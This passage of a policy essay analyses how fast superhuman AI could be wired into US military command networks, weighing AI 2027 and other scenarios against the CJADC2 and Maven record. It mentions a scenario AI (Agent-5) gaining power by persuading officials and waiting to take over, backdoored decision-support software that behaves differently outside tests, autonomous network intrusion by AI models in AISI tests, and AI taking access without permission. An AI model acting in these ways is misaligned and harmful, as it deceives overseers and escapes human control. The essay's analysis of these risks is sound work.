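The forecasts then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a slightly weaker milestone, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. In the group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction,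 superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted to delay it.

If everything in *AI 2027* happened at 70 to 90 percent of its original pace from publication in April 2025, the military deployment of mid-2028 would slip to between late 2028 and late 2029. But there is no particular reason to expect military decisions and purchasing to slow in the same proportion as AI research. The forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government action to slow it. That assumption is reasonable for forecasting a technology, but the new dates are for when the AI could exist and would be a poor guide to when a military will use it.

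### Military advantage from faster research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an earlier version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that hundreds of millions of copies of it could then automate AI research, fitting a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expected the resulting superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The essay's overview gives no date for military use.

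*Summary of Situational Awareness* explains that the advantage in this account comes from speeding up all of science and technology. An AI that designs weapons needs laboratories, test ranges and factories but not a place in the command network, so the four degrees of connection do not cover this route to military power.

An undated OpenAI paper on international security gives an example in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The ten years to 2040 would then bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines, which deter an attack because they are hard to find. Before the last one deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond where planners expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life.

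In a case like this, the slowness of military institutions would not protect anyone. A country could lose its advantage because its rival's research moved faster than its own purchasing, even if neither had connected an AI to a single weapon. Research alone would not be enough, though, because the rival would still have to manufacture the sensors, put them in the sea and build a kill chain to get their data to something that could attack a submarine.

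### A war run by AI agents

*Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, describes the scenario that would require the most from a network. Lacey expects AI to control military operations entirely in conflicts beyond 2030, at least in the decisive early battles. He expects any country to lose if it keeps humans in the loop, or even "on" the loop, where they do not approve each action but can step in to stop it. People would still decide whether to start a war, but the systems could defend themselves without permission.

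In Lacey's scenario, thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, attack by air, sea and land. AI agents command them at several levels. If a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones attacking the first, an agent can reassign some of the remaining 9,000. If the whole swarm is lost, a higher-level agent sends drones from elsewhere. The agents also direct conventional forces, including missiles and aircraft.

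Lacey anticipates that communications will fail and so has some agents travel with the swarms. This is sensible, but a swarm that is cut off cannot report its losses or receive corrections from higher command. Lacey also claims that decisions will take microseconds, but this can't be true of the battle as a whole. A radio signal needs half a millisecond to travel 150 kilometers, and a drone flying at 200 kilometers an hour needs 45 minutes. Agents could certainly fight over computer networks faster than people can follow, but for most of the drones, the flight would take far longer than the decision.

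In this scenario, humans control the system through a statement of the commander's intent, probably tens of thousands of pages long, which officers and AI prepare before the war. It is the only order the commander gives the system. Reading 30,000 pages at two minutes a page would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, so the commander would probably approve a document that no one person had read.

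Lacey starts with Maven's record in Iran and cites the same fiftyfold gain in targeting speed that CSIS reported, but credits Claude with most of it. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about an AI that commands the forces carrying out the strikes.

### How much time the scenarios allow

The table counts from superintelligence, or from AGI in Lacey's case.

| Scenario | Military use | Months allowed | What the AI does |
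|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Leaders consult it by December 2027 | None | Advises leaders |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Faster deployment across the military by mid-2028 | About 6 | Not specified; probably plans and sends orders |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Large numbers of new weapons in 2029 | 12 to 24 | Runs new robots |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Robots for war in May 2028 | About 1 | Designs and helps run new robots |
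| *Situational Awareness* | No date in the overview | Not given | Speeds up research |
| Small Wars Journal | Conflicts beyond 2030 | Not given; AGI by 2035 at the latest | Sends orders to existing forces and runs new drones |

The six months for deployment across the military is the most ambitious of these figures if it includes existing ships and aircraft. But the text could also mean mostly more planning software and more generals asking for advice, which would be much less ambitious.

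Rostcheck (2024) argued in *Notes on Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness paper* that Aschenbrenner greatly underestimates the gap between developing AI in a laboratory and deploying it widely. The criticism is about AI in general, but it seems to apply particularly well to armed forces because they keep their equipment for decades.

Lacey replies that people raised similar objections to *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, whose timelines have so far proved "remarkably accurate". But those successes mostly concern AI itself. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, whose decisions are harder to predict. Access to data and authority over weapons depend on such political decisions, so a good record on computing is only a weak reason to trust a forecast about command networks.

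Lacey also points out that Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, and argues that US industry could make hundreds of millions. This is a good answer to doubts about production, but not to the question of how the agents would get working links to the missiles and aircraft they direct alongside the drones.

In *AI 2027*, fear of China makes leaders waive rules and accept risks they would otherwise refuse. That could plausibly remove delays caused by people withholding permission. It would do less about delays caused by the radios already installed in ships and aircraft, which the story largely avoids by having new machines built.

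Some readers have the opposite complaint, that the AI takes too long to take over. The question comes up in AXRP's interview with one of the scenario's authors, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the story, the AI waits out of caution. Agent-5 cares more about succeeding than about succeeding soon, and its successor keeps gathering power long after most people have come to trust it.

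## How far the precedent applies to superhuman AI

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence spreads across the US armed forces in about six months. The Pentagon has worked on CJADC2 for more than seven years, which makes six months seem far too short. But the Maven Smart System (MSS), now part of CJADC2, spread much faster than CJADC2 as a whole, and AI is far better at this kind of work than it was when either began.

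### Two calendars

| Year | CJADC2 as a whole | MSS |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Pentagon sets two initial goals | The XVIII Airborne Corps has not yet tried it |
| 2020 | The coordinating team starts work | The corps runs its first test in August |
| 2022 | The Pentagon issues an implementation plan | The corps relies on MSS for targeting |
| 2024 | The Pentagon announces a "minimum viable capability", then lists 12 functions | Palantir gets a five-year contract |
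| 2025 | GAO finds no framework for tracking progress | More than 20,000 people use it by May |
| 2026 | GAO's three recommendations are still open in July | Every combatant command has licenses by early in the year |

Even the faster calendar is slow compared with the scenarios. By Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's dates, MSS took about five and a half years to get from its first corps test to licenses at every combatant command, eleven times as long as *AI 2027* allows.

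Much of the growth came late, however. According to CSIS, Palantir claims the number of users doubled every six months for more than two years. If that continued from the current 80,000 or so, all of the Pentagon's nearly three million service members and civilian employees would have accounts in about two and a half years. But an account only lets someone see the data already in MSS.

The timelines for CJADC2 and MSS differ partly because they measure different things. The Pentagon could have declared CJADC2 a success in early 2026 if it had defined it as a shared map and targeting tool at every combatant command. MSS would still be unfinished if success required an accurate ammunition count from every artillery unit. CJADC2 can't be given a completion date because it has no agreed measure of completion.

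Installing MSS was also different from building CJADC2 connections. MSS went to headquarters that already had computers and secure networks, so nobody had to take an aircraft out of service to install it. Each headquarters could start using it without waiting for the others, whereas a data link is useless until both ends have it. Commanders wanted MSS, while the services had to pay for many CJADC2 connections that mostly helped somebody else.

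One platform can therefore spread without a central plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe units buying and trying AI tools for their own problems, which they think helps rapid innovation but makes coordination harder. This kind of unit-by-unit adoption is a reasonable model for how a much better AI would reach headquarters, but a poor one for how it would reach a destroyer's radar.

### Sixty months of invented work

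Earlier delays came from software, equipment and officials who could withhold approval. As an invented example, suppose that connecting a force takes 60 months, with 20 months each for writing software, getting approvals and installing equipment, one after another.

| Change | Software | Approvals | Installation | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Software goes ten times faster | 2 | 20 | 20 | 42 |
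| Approvals also fall to a quarter | 2 | 5 | 20 | 27 |
| Installation also takes half as long | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

Once the total is down to 27 months, installation takes up about three quarters of it. Speeding up the software a thousandfold instead of tenfold would save less than two more months. The air tasking cycle is limited in the same way, because speeding up part of it leaves the rest taking just as long.

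The answer depends on the mix of work and how much of it can be done at the same time. A planning tool for headquarters might need no new equipment, in which case its 40 months of software work and approvals would fall to 7. If all three kinds of work could be done at the same time, the original job would take only 20 months, but speeding up the software work would not shorten it further because the mechanics would still need 20 months.

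The 60 months could also begin before superhuman AI arrives. The Pentagon has been connecting systems for decades, so some of the work would already be done if superhuman AI arrived in 2028. But people would probably have made the easiest connections first.

There is a similar dispute about AI research. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder makes that research five times faster. *Review: AI 2027*, in *Inference Magazine*, puts the likely gain between 20 percent and threefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. The scenario team estimates that AI has since progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the superhuman coder doesn't exist yet. But it is some reason to be careful with bottleneck arguments, including the one in the table, because people work harder on a bottleneck once it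 is the only thing holding them up.

### How much of the software AI can write

The tenfold speedup in software is the easiest of these assumptions to compare with evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much work the company's researchers can hand to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

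| Time the task would take a person | Agents' success rate without human help, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the increase may not come from better AI.

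To make a job ten times faster, agents have to do at least 90 percent of the work. Suppose an adapter between two military systems takes an engineer 20 working days, and agents can finish 35 percent of that work unaided. The engineer still has 13 days of work, so the job gets done only about 1.5 times faster. This estimate is too low, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone. Still, it suggests that the tenfold figure is a forecast rather than a description of what agents can do in late 2026. If the trend since March continues, a tenfold speedup could look modest by the time superhuman AI arrives.

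Success also varied a lot by type of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Connecting military systems seems closer to the harder task, though this is only a guess, because the new code has to work reliably inside something large that other people built. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

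The cost of the AI is unlikely to stop the Pentagon. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, a hundred military engineers would use $60 million worth in 250 days, about 3 percent of the 2027 request for the budget line that funds MSS.

The rules for using AI-written code may matter more. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 encourages AI-assisted programming, including for connecting systems. But *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction also treats AI-written code as "unverified input". The code must go through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Developers may not put non-public code or schematics into AI tools that the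 department hasn't approved.

These are sensible rules for software that may help aim a missile, but they reduce the gain from AI. If human review takes 5 of the hypothetical 20 months of software work and doesn't get faster, speeding up everything else tenfold cuts the total to 6.5 months instead of 2. AI can help with the review too, and officials might relax the rules if they came to trust it more.

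AI should also help clean up the scattered records that planners need. Current AI can convert thousands of messy spreadsheets to a standard format. But someone has to hand over the spreadsheets, and go and count the shells when a spreadsheet is wrong. The AI would also have to ask a maintenance sergeant for anything the sergeant knows but has never written down.

### Permission

Greater intelligence does not give an AI the authority to decide who may see a file. If Australia and Japan haven't agreed to share data with each other, a superhuman AI could draft the agreement in seconds, but both governments would still have to sign it. Pentagon leaders ordered common data standards in 2006 and were still ordering offices to open up their data in January 2026. Computing improved enormously in those twenty years, but the data's owners did not become much more willing to share it.

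Some of the delay is clerical, though. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot program that will use AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The memo behind the program attributes "dysfunction" to outdated procedures. Software that prepares the file could save most of a three-week delay if the request spends that time in a queue before an hour's review, but almost none of it if the official doesn't want to release the data.

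Pressure from above can move a reluctant official. The Army got its contractors to open their interfaces within weeks, and Transportation Command's staff built dozens of tools in the first two weeks of the war with Iran. So approvals could plausibly take a quarter of their usual time, at least inside one service. This is less plausible for allies and intelligence agencies, which the Secretary of Defense cannot simply order to cooperate.

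War can also tighten the rules. During the Iran campaign, Central Command restricted planning details that the services had previously shared. Before the strike on the school at Minab, however, commanders bypassed warnings about old data. This saved time, but the warnings were right, and faster approval is an improvement only if someone still does the checks.

A superhuman AI might also be very good at persuading people. It could work out which official has the authority to release data, answer each objection and propose a narrower release that avoids the problem. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gets much of its power this way. Officials who expected this might reasonably become more cautious about taking an AI's advice on what it should be allowed to see.

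### Old aircraft and new drones

Installation is the hardest step to shorten in the invented example. An AI could schedule the work for when a tanker is already in the hangar, or design a radio that takes fewer hours to fit, but mechanics would still have to fit it and crews would still have to test it in flight. A war might even slow the work, because commanders would need their tankers in the air.

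The Pentagon could avoid much of this work by building new forces around one network, and it is now planning an organization that might do so. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team in charge aims for an initial operational capability, meaning a first working version, by October 1, 2027. Its memo of November 30 set several earlier deadlines:

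- By December 4, send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By December 31, confer with Congress on the command's legal authorities.
- By January 7, nominate a commander.

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". Depending on the details, this could let one organization both buy equipment and fight with it. That would be a substantial change, because the separation of buyers and fighters has hampered joint networks since before CJADC2. A command that controlled purchasing could refuse to buy any drone that didn't use its data link.

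The command may not get that power. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. Under the memo's fallback, the secretary would delegate whatever authorities are available, but a later secretary could take them back. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command. Components are normal for a combatant command, but they could let each service keep buying drones in its own format. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and doesn't mention a common network.

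The October 2027 deadline is for a working command, which is much easier to create than a connected fleet. Even a perfectly connected drone fleet would avoid the old problems only while it fought alone. If a drone finds a ship and a bomber has to sink it, someone has to link the new network to the bomber.

### A larger target

Connecting forces also gives attackers more points of entry. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list ways an adversary could corrupt decision support software, such as tampering with its training data, feeding it false sensor readings, or planting behavior that stays hidden in tests and appears only under certain conditions. A false reading that would mislead one crew in an isolated system could mislead every headquarters that uses the same map in a shared one.

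AI has made such attacks easier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

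Zero Energy was a much harder target. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, the network had gone through threat modeling and a security design review, and the team had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

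The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested one of the same two models, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so the difference probably lies in the targets or the conditions. It also found that the model was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, at 52 percent against 51, which matters because people monitor military networks.

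Even with those limits, this was a large jump in eight months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A Pentagon official who took the result seriously might well want more testing before approving each new link, which would lengthen the 20 months of approvals.

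Defenders can use the same ability. At $50 a run, engineers could test every new connection by attacking it before they switched it on. They would then have to fix any flaws they found, which might take an afternoon for a web application and much longer for software aboard a submarine at sea.

The argument about permissions also weakens if an AI can break into networks, because the AI could then take access without waiting for people to grant it. It would still get only the connections that already exist. Breaking into an operations center, for example, wouldn't let it reach an aircraft that lacks the necessary radio. Better connections would therefore make a force more useful both to its owners and to a hostile AI that broke in.

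Jamming is a separate problem, and AI can help by reducing the need for a network. Some drones in the Russia-Ukraine war use onboard AI to find their targets because jamming stops people from controlling them remotely. These drones can finish an attack without a signal, but they can't receive new orders without one. A force of these drones would therefore be harder to jam but would give a central AI less to direct.

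### The organization around the AI

Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former Navy intelligence officer, makes a broader argument for delay in an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished in March. He writes that "digital systems are only as good as the organizations that use them". US forces could use AI throughout the targeting process in Iran because they had spent decades learning to gather intelligence, choose targets, coordinate strikes and assess damage, and because many people kept the systems running.

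One of Lindsay's examples is Igloo White, an early attempt to connect sensors with shooters. During the Vietnam War, it collected intelligence in a central computer to coordinate air strikes on North Vietnamese supply lines. Vietnamese decoys often led it to send aircraft after targets that weren't there.

The war with Iran fits this argument. MSS was most useful for strikes, where the procedures and data already existed, while defense against drones still depended heavily on improvisation. The argument also explains why another military might buy similar software and get much less out of it.

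It is less clear how well the argument applies to superhuman AI. Lindsay writes about tools that need an organization around them, and an AI that outperformed the best staff officers could do much of the organizing. It could write the procedures, train each soldier individually and identify which steps people kept getting wrong. People would still need practice. The XVIII Airborne Corps took two years and a series of exercises to make MSS routine. An AI tutor might shorten that considerably, but live exercises would still take time because trucks have to drive to the range.

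Lindsay also argues that because AI has no values of its own, it makes predictions while people make judgments, so more military AI makes people more important. This describes current practice reasonably well, at least on paper. As a forecast, it assumes that people will keep making the judgments, and in several of the scenarios they do not.

### The four degrees of connection

**Advice.** An AI that only advises leaders needs little more than a secure computer. US staff were using Claude in a major war about 15 months after Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic. The next model from an approved supplier could presumably arrive faster, although the difficulty of replacing Claude suggests that changing suppliers still takes months. The six months in *AI 2027* are easily long enough to deploy an AI adviser if the computers and contracts are in place.

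Pentagon policy also restricts AI advisers less than AI weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the department's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that recommends targets or courses of action. They think this is a mistake, because the software determines which options a commander sees and in what order, and so shapes the decision before anyone formally makes it. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement that uses AI-generated targets, and people to review each target at every stage. These rules would add time, but a careful headquarters ought to spend much of that time anyway.

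**Planning.** An AI planner for military staffs needs software and approvals but little new hardware. In the invented example, it would take 7 months instead of 40, which is close to the time *AI 2027* allows. Much of the work is also done, since every combatant command already has MSS. An AI could quickly take over a large part of strike planning because MSS holds the data. Taking over ammunition supply or the full air plan would be slower because units would first have to share their records.

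**Orders to existing forces.** This degree of control needs all three kinds of work and takes 27 months in the example. An AI could direct existing forces much sooner if commanders simply passed on the orders it wrote, which would be enough for a scenario that can work at the speed of the current system. The extra months would go into building direct links that let the AI redirect ships and aircraft within seconds.

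The CJADC2 record is least informative about new robots, because it is mostly about getting old equipment to work together. For new robots, manufacturing time replaces installation time, and records of wartime drone production would be a better guide to how long that takes. People also have to decide whether to arm the robots, and the directive on autonomous weapons applies to that decision. Hegseth's command will be an early test of whether the Pentagon can keep a new force on one network, although its first year will mostly concern authority and staffing.

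### Weaknesses of the precedent

CJADC2 is one country's experience. The United States has large, independent services, many contractors and equipment from several decades, which make integration harder. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments as other examples of AI decision support systems. Ukraine adopted Delta while fighting for its survival, so its experience may be a better guide to what a frightened government would do. China's leaders might find it easier to impose a common standard, but central control can also lead officials to hide problems, and radios would still take as long to install.

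Most of the record also comes from years without a major war. The good figures from Iran cover only 38 days. They show that staff will adopt software very quickly under pressure, but that period was too short to show whether the Pentagon would rebuild its data links as urgently in a three-year war. A country that believed it was losing might ground part of its tanker fleet to install radios, which nobody running a peacetime program would propose.

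The record is hard to turn into a forecast because the goal keeps changing. The Pentagon has been working on CJADC2 for seven years so far. As an estimate of the total time needed, seven years is probably too short for the full concept, in which every service and ally shares data, and too long for a system that connects a dozen headquarters.

The largest difference is in what AI can do. For most of the period since 2019, no AI could have written a reliable adapter or read a foreign disclosure policy, so the time engineers spent on software is a poor guide to how long the same work would take in 2028. The record on installation should hold up better, because mechanics still have to install the radios. The record on approvals is harder to apply. GAO made similar complaints about divided authority in 1993, 2006 and 2025, despite big improvements in bandwidth and computing over that time. But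 superhuman AI might be able to prepare an official's paperwork, argue with the official, or access systems without permission, which those improvements could not do.
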